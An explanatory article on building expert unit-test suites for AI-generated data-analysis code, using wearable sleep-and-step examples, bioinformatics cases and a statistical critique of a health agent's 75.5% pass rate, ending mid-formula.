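Models may not check whether the data are sufficient unless told to. When Heydari and colleagues scored plans from Gemini 2.0 Flash without the health agent's instructions, the plans earned 5.3% on the data sufficiency part of the rubric. The health agent, which was explicitly prompted to make such checks, earned 66.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

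### Data transformations: which night belongs to which day

Heydari and colleagues set out to test capabilities that include filtering rows, cleaning messy records, joining tables and aggregating values, for example into monthly averages. The paper describes such tests but doesn't show the code for any of them, so the following example is invented. It uses the same question about short nights and again assumes that each row of the table holds a day and the night after it.

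| Day | Steps that day | Sleep the following night (minutes) | Steps the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Tuesday | 4,000 | 450 | 9,500 |
| Wednesday | 9,500 | 210 | 4,500 |
| Thursday | 4,500 | 460 | 8,800 |
| Friday | 8,800 | 440 | not yet known |

This person is much less active after a short night. They took 4,000 and 4,500 steps on the days after the short nights, Monday and Wednesday, an average of 4,250. They averaged 9,150 after the two longer nights that have next-day data.

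A program that ignores the order of events takes sleep and steps from the same row:

```python
    next_steps = days["steps"]
```

It now pairs the short nights with Monday's 9,000 steps and Wednesday's 9,500, which average 9,250. The other three rows average about 5,767. This reverses the conclusion, because the program has measured activity before short nights rather than after them. This person may sleep badly after busy days, but the program was meant to answer a different question.

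Five days would trigger the refusal, so a test of the whole function needs a longer fixture. Repeating the five rows fifteen times gives 30 short nights, and 44 longer nights with a next day:

```python
def test_night_before():
    days = pd.DataFrame(
        {"sleep_minutes": [200, 450, 210, 460, 440] * 15,
         "steps": [9000, 4000, 9500, 4500, 8800] * 15},
        index=pd.date_range("2026-01-01", periods=75))
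    result = analysis(days)
    assert result["short"] == 4250
    assert round(result["other"]) == 9102
```

The second figure differs slightly from 9,150 because the data now include the next day, with 9,000 steps, for most Fridays. The program that uses the same row returns 9,250 and 5,767, and fails. The other tests don't catch its error because it still rejects five days of data and chooses a statistical test based on the shape of the data.

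The assertions check the averages themselves because checking only which one is larger would be too weak. A program that shifts the steps in the wrong direction pairs each night with the day before the one that night follows. On the five-day table, it returns 4,000 for short nights and about 7,667 for the others. The average for short nights is correctly lower, but only by accident, and a test that checked only for that would accept the program.

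Missing days can cause a similar error. Without `freq="D"`, the call to `shift` moves values by one row instead of one date. If the watch wasn't worn on Tuesday and the table has no row for that day, the program matches Monday's short night to Wednesday's 9,500 steps. A fixture would need a gap in its dates to catch this, and the one above has none.

#### How the device records a night

Whether the shift is correct depends on how the table dates a night's sleep. The summary table's documentation describes its sleep column only as the total sleep time for each day. Fitbit's *get sleep log by date*, a reference page for programmers, defines a sleep record's date as the date the sleep ended, so a night from Monday evening to Tuesday morning belongs to Tuesday. If the table follows that convention, Tuesday's row already contains the sleep from the night before Tuesday's steps, so using the same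 row is correct and shifting is a mistake.

According to Budhraja (2026), on the blog of the health-data vendor Sahha, Garmin also assigns a night's sleep to the day of waking, while Apple's HealthKit and Google's Health Connect store start and end times and have no rule for which day the sleep belongs to. Anyone who builds a daily table from HealthKit or Health Connect data has to choose a convention.

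The experts' own materials leave some doubt about which night's sleep each row holds. The rubric for analysis plans gives an example of a logical error in which the question is about sleep from the night before, but the plan uses the sleep data from the same day as the steps. The planning prompt suggests lagging sleep by one day to line it up with the next day's steps. Both are right if each row pairs a day with the night that follows it. But if the summary table keeps Fitbit's dates, the rubric's example of an error is a correct plan, and the prompt's example matches steps to sleep from two nights earlier. The table has columns for the full date and time of going to bed and waking up, so comparing those with the row's date would settle the question.

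Whether a programmer needs to shift the data depends on both the question and how the table dates each night. One of the paper's sample conversations covers the reverse question, whether the user gets more deep sleep on more active days, and gives a correlation of 0.134 between a day's steps and that night's deep sleep. This question needs a shift only if the table dates nights by the morning, while the question about the night before needs one only if the table dates them by the evening.

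#### Joins and units

Combining tables can also cause errors. To calculate how long a user sleeps on days when they exercise, a program has to join the activities table, which can have several rows per day, to the daily summary, which has one. If someone went for two runs on Monday and slept 400 minutes, then went for one run on Tuesday and slept 300, the correct average is 350 minutes. A simple join counts Monday twice and gives 367. The program runs without crashing, so to catch the error, the test data must include a day with more than one workout.

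Mixed units can also cause errors. The activities table records distance in miles and elevation gain in metres, so a program must convert them to the same unit before dividing gain by distance to find how steep a route was. The documentation states the units, so a careful programmer could write this test without knowing anything about wearables.

### Statistical logic: choosing the right test

To check the choice of statistical test, the experts used one fixture with normally distributed data and another with exponentially distributed data. In an exponential distribution, most values are small and a few are very large. The published fixture has 1,000 days, with random steps that average about 8,000 and random active zone minutes that average about 30. It replaces the sleep on every third night with new random values, to make sure that there are enough short nights. (The published code for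 this fixture contains some mistakes, but its purpose is clear.)

The assertions check the name of the statistical test in the function's output. For the exponential data, it must be Mann-Whitney U for both steps and active zone minutes. For the normal data, it must be the independent t-test.

The t-test divides the difference between two groups' averages by its standard error to assess how easily chance could produce a difference that large. The Mann-Whitney U test compares every value in one group with every value in the other to assess whether one group has the higher value more often than chance would explain.

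Comparing averages and comparing individual days in pairs can give opposite results. Suppose a person's step counts after five short nights are 4,000, 4,200, 4,400, 4,600 and 40,000, the last from a long hike. After five longer nights they are 5,000, 5,200, 5,400, 5,600 and 5,800. The averages are 11,440 and 5,400, which suggests the person is more active after short nights. But if each short-night count is paired with each longer-night count, the short-night count is higher in only five of the 25 pairs, all because of the hike. On an ordinary day, this person walks less after a short night. Step counts are often skewed like this, since they can't fall below zero and an occasional day is far above the rest.

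The plausible wrong program always uses the more familiar test:

```python
    test, name = ttest_ind, "t-test"
```

The incorrect program gives no result when there is too little data, matches the right days and returns the right averages. Its p-value falls between 0 and 1, as the correct program's does, so the output looks normal and only the exponential fixture exposes the mistake.

A program that always uses the Mann-Whitney U test makes the opposite mistake, but it passes on the exponential data. The unit tests need both fixtures, because with only one, a program could pass by using the same statistical test every time without checking the data.

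If a program checks normality at the usual 5% level, a truly normal sample still fails the check one time in twenty. With two groups, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, so a test that drew new random data on each run would reject correct programs about that often. The published fixtures avoid this by fixing the seed of the random number generator, so that every run uses the same data. The test writer still has to confirm that the chosen seed gives data that passes the check.

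The large number of days also helps. In a small sample, even exponential data can pass a normality test, and a correct program would then choose the t-test and fail the unit test.

Statisticians disagree about whether an analyst should check for normality before choosing a statistical test. In this suite, the plan already specifies what to do, and the unit tests check whether the code follows it. A program that always used the Mann-Whitney U test would fail, even though that approach might be statistically reasonable.

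### Similar checks in bioinformatics

Genetics has a close counterpart to the problem of matching nights to days. Files in the GFF format, which list the positions of genes, number the first base of a sequence as 1 and include the last base of each gene. Python numbers the first character of a string as 0 and leaves out the end position. To extract a gene, a program has to subtract one from the start:

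```python
genome[start - 1:end]   # right
genome[start:end]       # loses the first base
```

Cells read genes three bases at a time, and each group of three stands for one amino acid, a building block of protein. The sequence ATGGCCAAA reads as ATG, GCC, AAA, which gives methionine, alanine and lysine. A program that wrongly drops the first base reads TGG, CCA, with two bases left over, and returns tryptophan and proline, which is still a valid piece of protein. A test for this error needs only the nine letters as input and the three correct amino acids as the expected output, but its author has to know that GFF files number bases from 1.

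Besides the choice of statistical test, a unit test can check whether a program corrects for the number of comparisons. Suppose a study compares the activity of 20,000 genes in sick and healthy people. At the 5% level, about 1,000 genes would be expected to appear different even if none really were. A suitable fixture draws the data for both groups from the same distribution, again with a fixed seed, and the test asserts that the program reports almost no differences. A program that omits the correction runs without errors but returns a long list of genes.

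*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) instead tests generated bioinformatics code against existing functions. These came from 28 software repositories in the field, and people with bioinformatics knowledge selected the relevant ones. A testing program ran the original function, called the golden code, and the generated one on the same random numbers, strings and true-or-false values, up to 1,000 times, and compared the outputs. *BioCoder* also includes 253 exercises from Rosalind, a website that teaches bioinformatics, each with ten fixed test cases.

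Of the 189,663 outcomes reported, about 91% were syntax or runtime errors. Code that ran to the end gave 8,661 wrong answers and 7,982 correct ones. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models crash far less.

Random inputs expose some kinds of error more reliably than others. If the reference solution is right, almost any sequence exposes the missing first base, and almost any table of sleep and steps exposes a match to the wrong day. When an error appears only under particular conditions, such as too few short nights, random inputs expose it only if the generator produces those conditions. Someone who knows that the conditions matter can construct them directly.

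### What a tester without domain knowledge would catch

Professional testers have general methods for choosing inputs that would find many of the errors above. *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (Rodriguez, Rossi and Fernandez, 2025) describes two of the most common. *Equivalence partitioning* divides inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tests one example from each. *Boundary value analysis* tests values at the edges of those classes, where mistakes tend to be more common. The study compared tests written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and by an experienced developer for ten small Java programs, such as a password checker. It also examined whether the tests covered invalid inputs and allowed for rounding. GPT-4 tended to pick values from the middle of a range, even after repeated changes to its instructions.

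A tester who applies these methods to the question about short nights would check a night of exactly 240 minutes, which is not less than four hours, and groups of 29 and 30 days. The tester would also check an empty table and a missing step count, and write an assertion that allows for rounding in an average such as 5,766.67.

Some of these tests are better than the published example. The five-day fixture can't distinguish a program that requires 30 days in each group from one that requires 30 days in total, because both reject it. A fixture with 29 short nights and 100 longer ones can, because only the first program rejects it. A tester who knew nothing about sleep or statistics would probably write this second fixture if the docstring stated the rule.

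The comparison below is a judgement based on the example, because Heydari and colleagues did not ask general testers to write their own test suite. It assumes a competent tester who has either a docstring stating every rule of the plan or only the user's question.

| Mistake in the program | Tester with a full docstring | Tester with only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a night of exactly 240 minutes as short | Catches it | Catches it |
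| Crashes on an empty table | Catches it | Catches it |
| Has no minimum number of days | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Requires 30 days in total, not in each group | Catches it | Misses it |
| Uses a t-test on strongly skewed data | Catches it, with some help in building the fixture | Probably misses it |
| Matches sleep to the wrong day | Catches it if the docstring explains how the table dates a night | Probably misses it |

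Much of the experts' contribution is therefore in the specification. Once a docstring requires a function to refuse when either group has fewer than 30 days, testing that behavior takes ordinary skill. In the wearable-data suite, the same seven people wrote the docstrings and the tests, so the tests alone don't show how much their experience added.

The day-matching error is the hardest for a general tester to catch because the phrase "the night before" seems unambiguous. A tester filling in a small table by hand might put a short night and the tired day after it in the same row. If the real table dates nights by the evening, the program that reverses the conclusion will pass that test and the correct one will fail.

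## What the wearable-data suite found and how far its score can be trusted

Heydari and colleagues ran the 173 tests on code from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model given a short prompt, and from the health assistant's data science agent, which is built on the same family of models. On the first attempt, the agent passed 75.5% of the tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 58.4%. After up to five retries, the agent passed 79.0%. These are percentages of tests passed, not of questions answered correctly.

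The agent's lead is probably real, but the published statistics overstate the evidence for it because the 173 tests cover only 25 tasks. The pass rate also doesn't show how many of the 25 programs were fully correct or how many of the failures were silent errors.

### What differed between the two systems

Both systems worked from specifications the experts had written, so this comparison does not measure how well the agent plans an analysis. On the first attempt, the systems differed mainly in their prompts. The base model received a description of the tables, the docstring and a request for code. The agent also received a summary of the user's data, a list of libraries to import, the names of the function's inputs and several instructions about style and output.

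One of those instructions warns that the dates are in the table's index, the labels that pandas attaches to rows, and not in an ordinary column. This matters for any question about a period of time:

```python
days[days["datetime"] >= "2025-01-01"]   # stops with an error: no such column
days[days.index >= "2025-01-01"]         # works
```

The base model had this information too, but only in the description of one column. A single reminder could therefore explain some of the agent's advantage. Heydari and colleagues did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so the size of that effect is unknown.

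Retries raised the score from 75.5% to 79.0%, a gain of only about six tests. An average suite contains more tests than that, so repairing a single program could account for the whole gain. The preprint gives no score for the base model after retries, and no score for retrying without the error message.

A detailed prompt may also help a stronger model less than it helped Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports this effect for AMIE, another Google health agent. On a test of medication knowledge, newer general-purpose models without AMIE's added structure scored about as well as the full system.

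For the *Nature* version of their paper, Heydari and colleagues repeated the coding test with GPT and Claude models, with and without the agent's design. They report that the gains carried over but give the scores only in the supplement, so the main text does not show whether the advantage was still 17 points or had shrunk to two or three. The 75.5% is best read as a result for one older system rather than an estimate of how well current models analyse wearable data.

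### Kinds of error

Heydari and colleagues sorted the failures on the first attempt into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Base model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 44 of 173 (25.4%) | 19 of 173 (11.0%) |
| General programming | 16 of 129 (12.4%) | 16 of 154 (10.4%) |
| Calculation or logic | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 6 of 154 (3.9%) |
| Output content | 3 of 129 (2.3%) | 1 of 154 (0.6%) |
| All errors | 72 of 173 (41.6%) | 42 of 173 (24.3%) |

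(The 42 failures imply 131 passes, or 75.7%. The published 75.5% is slightly different, perhaps because it is an average over random resamples.)

The middle three rows have smaller denominators because Heydari and colleagues looked for those errors only where the data handling was sound. A program that selected the wrong rows and then used the wrong statistical test counts once, under data handling. The table therefore gives a minimum count of statistical mistakes. The models would probably have made more of these mistakes if they had also had to choose the method, but the docstrings were written from plans that already specified it.

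The agent failed 30 fewer tests than the base model, and data handling accounts for 25 of the 30. Both systems made 16 general programming errors, and the agent's rate is lower only because more of its results passed the first check. None of the differences in the middle three rows is statistically significant.

### How many failures a crash check would have caught

Heydari and colleagues do not report what share of the programs ran to the end, so readers cannot tell how many of these failures were silent errors and how many would have been noticed without a test. In their post for Google's research blog, they describe the agent as more reliable at generating "accurate, executable code", which combines accuracy with whether the code runs.

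The error table only slightly narrows the possible share of silent failures, to between a sixth and all of them for both the base model and the agent. In the preprint, Heydari and colleagues write that data-handling errors "typically result in unusable code", which could mean code that crashes or code whose output is worthless. If every data-handling and general programming error caused a crash, only the calculation and output errors would be silent, which account for 12 of the base model's 72 failures and 7 of the agent's 42. If none of them caused a crash, every failure would be silent.

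A program that crashes in a test on five days of data may still run well on a year of data, so a developer who tried it once on a typical user's records would see no problem. Some of the crashes the suite triggered may therefore have come from faults that such a simple check would have missed.

The benchmark is public, so anyone can fill this gap by rerunning it and recording, for each failed test, whether the program raised an error or returned a wrong value, and whether the same program runs on an ordinary table. Necula's Eurostat study shows how useful separate figures are. It reported both the share of programs that ran and the share that were right.

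### Tests that only one system passed

Both systems faced the same tests, so the most informative results are the ones where they differed. A test that both passed, or both failed, does not help to decide which system is better. *McNemar's test* therefore ignores those results. It counts the tests that only the first system passed, *b*, and the tests that only the second passed, *c*. If the systems were equally good, each of these tests would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The usual statistic, with a small correction because counts are whole numbers, is

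$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Heydari and colleagues report a value of 26.3 but not the two counts. The published figures are enough to work them out. The agent passed 131 tests and the base model 101, so *b* − *c* is 30 and the top of the fraction is 29², or 841. Dividing 841 by 26.3 gives 32 for *b* + *c*, so *b* is 31 and *c* is 1. (Without the correction, no pair of whole numbers gives 26.3.) The full breakdown is then:

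| | Base model passed | Base model failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passed | 100 | 31 | 131 |
| Agent failed | 1 | 41 | 42 |
| Total | 101 | 72 | 173 |

The agent passed all but one of the tests that the base model passed, plus 31 that the base model failed. If these 32 differing results were independent tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 65 million trials.

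The same calculation for data-handling errors, where the reported statistic is 12.3, gives 36 tests on which only the base model made such an error and 11 on which only the agent did. The base model can have passed at most one of those 11, so it failed at least ten of them in some other way. On those tests, the agent's prompt replaced one kind of error with another.

Comparing the systems test by test also gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any two models that have answered the same questions, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. The standard error of the 17-point difference is about 3 points when the pairing is taken into account, compared with about 5 if the same pass rates had come from two different sets of 173 tests.

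### 173 tests but only 25 tasks

All these calculations treat the 173 results as independent. The published standard error of 3.3 points for the agent does the same. It matches the textbook formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent results:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.757 \times 0.243}{173}} \approx 0.033$$

Heydari and colleagues calculated their error bars by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the results, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies between samples. The match with the formula indicates that they sampled individual tests.

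However, the tests come in 25 suites of about seven, and every test in a suite checks the same function. If a program looks for the dates in the wrong place, it may fail all seven tests, but those failures are evidence of only one mistake.

Miller gives a formula for results that come in groups like this. It starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results within a group:

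$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{suites}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j$$

Here *d* is a test's score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, minus the average score over all *n* tests. The second sum runs over every pair of tests, *i* and *j*, in the same suite. When two tests in a suite both pass or both fail, the product of their *d* values is positive, which increases the standard error.

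If every suite has the same number of tests, *m*, the formula becomes much simpler. Each test has *m* − 1 partners in its suite. The average product for a pair is the variance of the scores multiplied by ρ, the correlation between two tests in the same suite. Adding these up gives

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = SE \times \sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the quantity under the square root the *design effect*. Grouping the tests into suites has no effect when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 1 each suite passes or fails as a whole, and the 173 tests contain no more information than 25 independent tests.

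The preprint does not report ρ. If it were 0.3, with an average of 6.92 tests per suite, the design effect would be 1 + 5.92 × 0.3, or about 2.8. The standard error would rise from 3.3 to about 5.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate would widen from roughly 69–82% to roughly 65–86%. The 173 tests would give about as much information as 62 independent ones.

Miller's measurements on other benchmarks suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable guess. He calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three sets of grouped questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which translates each maths problem into ten languages, and 1.10 times for RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. Under the design effect formula, these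 ratios correspond to correlations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Correlations in that range would give the wearable-data suite's score a standard error of 4 to 7 points.

The true figure could be even higher. In a test suite, the model writes one program that every test runs, whereas in those three benchmarks it answers each question separately and can recover after a mistake.

### Calculating error bars by task

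A bootstrap can allow for the grouping by drawing whole suites instead of single tests. For the wearable-data suite, an analyst would pick 25 suites at random with replacement, calculate the pass rate over all their tests, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The spread of those pass rates is the standard error. The analyst doesn't have to guess ρ, because tests from the same suite stay together. Necula resampled by task in the same way in the Eurostat study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this method the standard remedy for clustered data and uses it for questions that appear in several paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A reported error of 3.3 where the right figure is 5.5 would be 40% too small.

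Another option is a statistical model in which each suite has its own level of difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) finds that this approach agrees with Miller's formula when the tests in every group are equally correlated. When some groups contain near-duplicates and others do not, the model's single correlation for all groups is only an approximation, while Miller's formula still works directly from the data. Expert-written suites may well vary in this way, since one author might write seven variations on one check and another seven different checks.

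Even the better methods are less reliable with only 25 tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With small sets of grouped questions, the intervals were too narrow even after the correction for clustering. For such cases, they recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with explicit assumptions about how much tasks vary. The 5.5-point figure is therefore approximate and may still be too low.

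Grouping also makes the comparison between the agent and the base model less precise. If ρ is 0.3 for the differences between them, the standard error of the agent's 17-point lead rises from 3 to about 5 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 7 to 27 points, which still excludes zero.

In the worst case, however, the 31 tests that only the agent passed could all come from about five suites. The agent would then have written five working programs where the base model wrote five broken ones, with the other 20 tasks even, and the comparison would rest on five results. If each result were a coin toss, all five would favor the same system about 6% of the time. If the 31 tests were spread over 15 suites, luck would be a very poor explanation. The preprint gives only totals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

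A standard error of 5 points also limits what the suite can do in future comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, the difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. Two good current models could easily be closer than that. (The standard error would be smaller if they disagreed on fewer tests.)

Running each model several times reduces the uncertainty in its score only up to a limit. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two answers per question instead of using one cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repetitions can't cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Ten programs for each of the 25 tasks would produce 1,730 test results but still cover only 25 tasks, so the repetitions can't be counted as extra tests.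 *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function for clustered standard errors for this reason.

### Scoring by test or by task

An agent could reach a pass rate of 75.5% in very different ways. It might write perfect programs for three quarters of the questions and useless ones for the rest, or nearly every program it writes might contain an error.

The difference appears when a suite counts as passed only if every test in it passes. If the tests in a seven-test suite failed independently, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.755⁷, or about 14%. If they always passed or failed together, it would be about 76%. The table below also uses seven tests per suite. It adds a case in between, calculated with the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes.

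| How failures are grouped | Agent: suites fully passed | Base model: suites fully passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 14% | 2% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within suites | 38% | 17% |
| Each suite passes or fails as a whole | 76% | 58% |

The result could be even lower than in the first row. The agent failed 42 tests, enough for at least one failure in each of the 25 suites, which would leave no fully correct program. Heydari and colleagues do not report how many suites the agent fully passed, although the test results would be enough to calculate it.

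This also makes the 75.5% hard to compare with HumanEval scores, which count whole problems solved. The comparable figure for the health agent is somewhere in the second column of the table and may be far below 75.5%.

Scoring by task is closer to functional correctness, since a function that fails any valid test does not meet its specification. It also gives no credit to a program that does nothing useful. In the suite about short nights, a function that always returns the message about insufficient data would pass the edge-case test. If every suite had one such test, a system that refused every request would pass 25 of the 173 tests, or 14%, but would score zero by task.

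The stricter rule has its own problems. It gives the same score to a program that mishandles one rare case as to a program that crashes immediately. It also depends on how many tests the experts wrote, because adding a test to a suite can lower the score but never raise it. The score is also less precise, since if the agent fully passed 38% of 25 suites, the standard error would be nearly 10 points.

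Scoring by test gives more weight to complicated questions, because the experts wrote more tests for them. A model that passes all 12 tests for one question and none of the four tests for another has passed 75% of the tests but answered only half the questions correctly. An evaluator can count every question equally and still give partial credit by calculating the pass rate for each question and averaging those rates.

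The best choice depends on who will use the score. A developer improving the agent needs results by test, preferably sorted by kind of error, because they show what to fix. A company deciding whether to let the agent answer customers' questions should look first at the share of tasks fully passed, then at which tests the other programs failed. Giving an answer when five days of data are too few affects mainly new users, while matching sleep to the wrong day affects everyone who asks about the night before.

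## How an expert test suite is built

To build a test suite, experts choose tasks and write a specification and a reference solution for each one. They then choose inputs, work out the right answers and decide how close an output must be to count as correct. Before using the suite to score any model, they should try it on programs they already know to be right or wrong, and have a second expert review it.

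Most of the examples below use one invented task, which is to measure whether a person's resting heart rate is rising or falling.

### Choosing tasks and specifying the output

The tasks should resemble the work the generated code will do. The wearable-data suite started from real questions from users. For *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), scientists contributed problems from scripts they use in their own research. Few of those scripts were public, so models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, draws mainly on changes that the maintainers of six scientific software packages had already accepted. Its reviewers rejected tasks whose descriptions left the expected behaviour unclear.

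"Is my resting heart rate coming down?" is too vague to test. The specification has to fix the measure, the unit and the form of the output:

```python
def weekly_trend(days):
    """Return the trend in resting heart rate, in beats per minute per week.
    days has one row per date (its index) and a column "rhr".
    The trend is the slope of the least-squares line through the readings.
    Leave out dates without a reading.
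    If fewer than 14 readings remain, return None."""
```

If the specification didn't say "per week", a program that returned −0.1 (per day) and one that returned −0.7 (per week) could both be right about the same data. Experts easily overlook such gaps because they take their own field's conventions for granted. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited the 65 SciCode problems used for testing and classified 262 defects, 177 of which took scientific knowledge to recognise. The largest group of these, with 77 defects, was conventions that the specification never stated, such as whether to number the parts of a quantum system from 0 or 1.

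Clearer specifications may also have raised scores more than better tests did. When Hu and colleagues regraded four models' original programs with corrected tests, they saw only 20% to 35% of the eventual gain in solved subproblems. The rest came when the models wrote new programs from the corrected specifications, though some of it could be due to luck.

### Writing the reference solution and choosing inputs

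The slope of the least-squares line through points (*x*, *y*) is

$$\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where the bars denote averages. A reference solution can follow the formula directly:

```python
    rhr = days["rhr"].dropna()
    if len(rhr) < 14:
        return None
    weeks = (rhr.index - rhr.index[0]).days.to_numpy() / 7
    dx = weeks - weeks.mean()
    dy = rhr.to_numpy() - rhr.mean()
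    return (dx * dy).sum() / (dx ** 2).sum()
```

Test writers should record which Python library versions they used. Hu and colleagues found that the unchanged reference code for five SciCode subproblems returned different values in a newer software environment. They now run every program under both a 2024 and a 2025 set of libraries and accept it if it passes under either. This changed seven to nine of the 287 subproblems from fail to pass for each of the four models they analysed.

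Experts can choose test inputs using the general methods of equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis. The docstring specifies different behavior for 13 readings than for 14, so the suite needs a fixture on each side of that boundary. It also needs a table with missing dates and a complete one. An expert might add a heart rate that never changes, whose trend is exactly zero.

### Where the expected answers come from

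If every expected answer came from the reference solution, the tests would repeat its mistakes. Experts can get answers in four other ways, each of which misses some kinds of error.

One way to get the expected answer for a test is to calculate it by hand. Suppose a person's daily heart-rate readings are 62 for seven days and 60 for the next seven, so each is one beat from the average of 61. With time measured in weeks from the middle of the fortnight, the least-squares slope is −7 divided by about 4.643, or about −1.508 per week. A program that subtracts the first week's average from the second's returns −2 and fails the test.

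An expert can instead start from the answer and construct data that must produce it. A heart rate that falls by exactly 0.1 beats a day has a trend of −0.7 per week:

```python
def test_steady_fall():
    dates = pd.date_range("2026-01-01", periods=28)
    days = pd.DataFrame({"rhr": [60 - 0.1 * d for d in range(28)]},
                        index=dates)
    assert weekly_trend(days) == pytest.approx(-0.7, abs=1e-6)
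```

Such data can be too regular to expose some errors. On a perfectly straight line, comparing weekly averages also gives −0.7, so the program that the hand calculation showed to be wrong would pass this test.

In some fields, theory or published research provides the known answer. One SciCode test uses the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The two-dimensional version loses its magnetism at a temperature of about 2.269 in the model's units, so a correct simulation has to reproduce that figure.

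Another source is an independent implementation. SciPy's `linregress` function also calculates least-squares slopes, so an expert can compare its results with the reference solution's on any number of tables. Testers call this *differential testing*. A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, or whether either is. In *BioTester*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write second versions of functions from 194 bioinformatics tools. They found notable differences in 777 functions but judged only 80 to be clear departures from the intended behaviour. The others involved unusual inputs or alternative methods that might be acceptable.

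Two programmers can misread the same column in the same way, so agreement between them does not prove that they are right. For the BioCoder benchmark, Tang and colleagues confirmed that each piece of reference code matched its own output on every test. That check can reveal output that varies from run to run, but it misses reference code that gives the same wrong output every time.

#### Relations between two runs

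Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for an input but an expert knows how the answer should change when the input changes. *Metamorphic testing* checks such a relation. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes it as

$$f(g(X)) = h(f(X))$$

where *f* is the program, *X* is the input, *g* is a change to the input and *h* is the matching change to the output. If *g* adds five beats to every reading, the trend should stay the same. If *g* doubles every reading, the trend should double. A tester can check both on a real user's records without knowing that user's true trend.

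*AInsteinBench* gives an example from OpenMM, a program that simulates molecules. OpenMM splits its calculation of electrical energy into two parts. A setting called alpha determines the split and should not affect the total. But for a single charged particle, changing alpha from 3 to 4 changed the energy by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole, because the program lacked a correction term. An AI agent added the term, which cut the difference to about 0.001. A finer grid and stricter error settings then cut it to about 0.00002, which suggests that the remaining difference was approximation error and not another fault.

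Wrong programs can satisfy a relation too. If `weekly_trend` divided the days by 8 instead of 7, every trend would be one seventh too large, but both heart-rate relations would still hold. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy them. According to *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), testers usually have to identify the relations from their own knowledge of the program and can miss important ones. Metamorphic tests therefore work best alongside at least one test with a known answer.

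### Setting a numerical tolerance

Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and in Python `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits, so a test of a calculated number needs a tolerance. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, accepts an actual value *a* for an expected value *e* if

$$|a - e| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\times|e|$$

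The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, while the relative tolerance, rtol, grows with the expected value. A relative tolerance alone allows no error when the expected value is zero, as it is for the unchanging heart rate.

The tolerance should be larger than the differences between correct methods and smaller than the errors the test has to catch. An expert can measure both. For the trend, the formula and `linregress` should agree to within a billionth. To find an error the test has to catch, the expert can delete the readings from the middle 14 days of the steadily falling heart rate above. The right answer is still −0.7, but a program that fills the gap with zeros returns −0.61. A tolerance of 0.1 would accept that answer, while one of 0.000001 would reject it and still leave plenty of room for rounding.

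Experts can also write tests that are too strict. Hu and colleagues found SciCode tests with a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵. Python's standard floating-point numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart near 1, so a few rounding steps can exceed that limit, and the tests rejected every correct program. Hu and colleagues loosened the tolerances just enough to allow for legitimate differences in method and rounding.

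### Testing programs that use random numbers

Fixing the random seed makes a fixture repeatable, but when generated programs use random numbers themselves, two correct programs can draw the numbers in a different order and return different results from the same seed. Hu and colleagues counted 22 SciCode defects of this kind. One test of a simulated helium atom depended on a particular sequence of random numbers, so they replaced it with a check that the average energy was within 0.05 hartree (a unit of energy) of helium's known value.

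Statistics can provide the tolerance for a unit test. A permutation test compares two groups by shuffling members between them many times and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Suppose one group has step counts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and the other has 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000. Six values can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those give a difference this large in either direction, so the exact p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

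A program that uses *N* shuffles estimates this value with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{N}}$$

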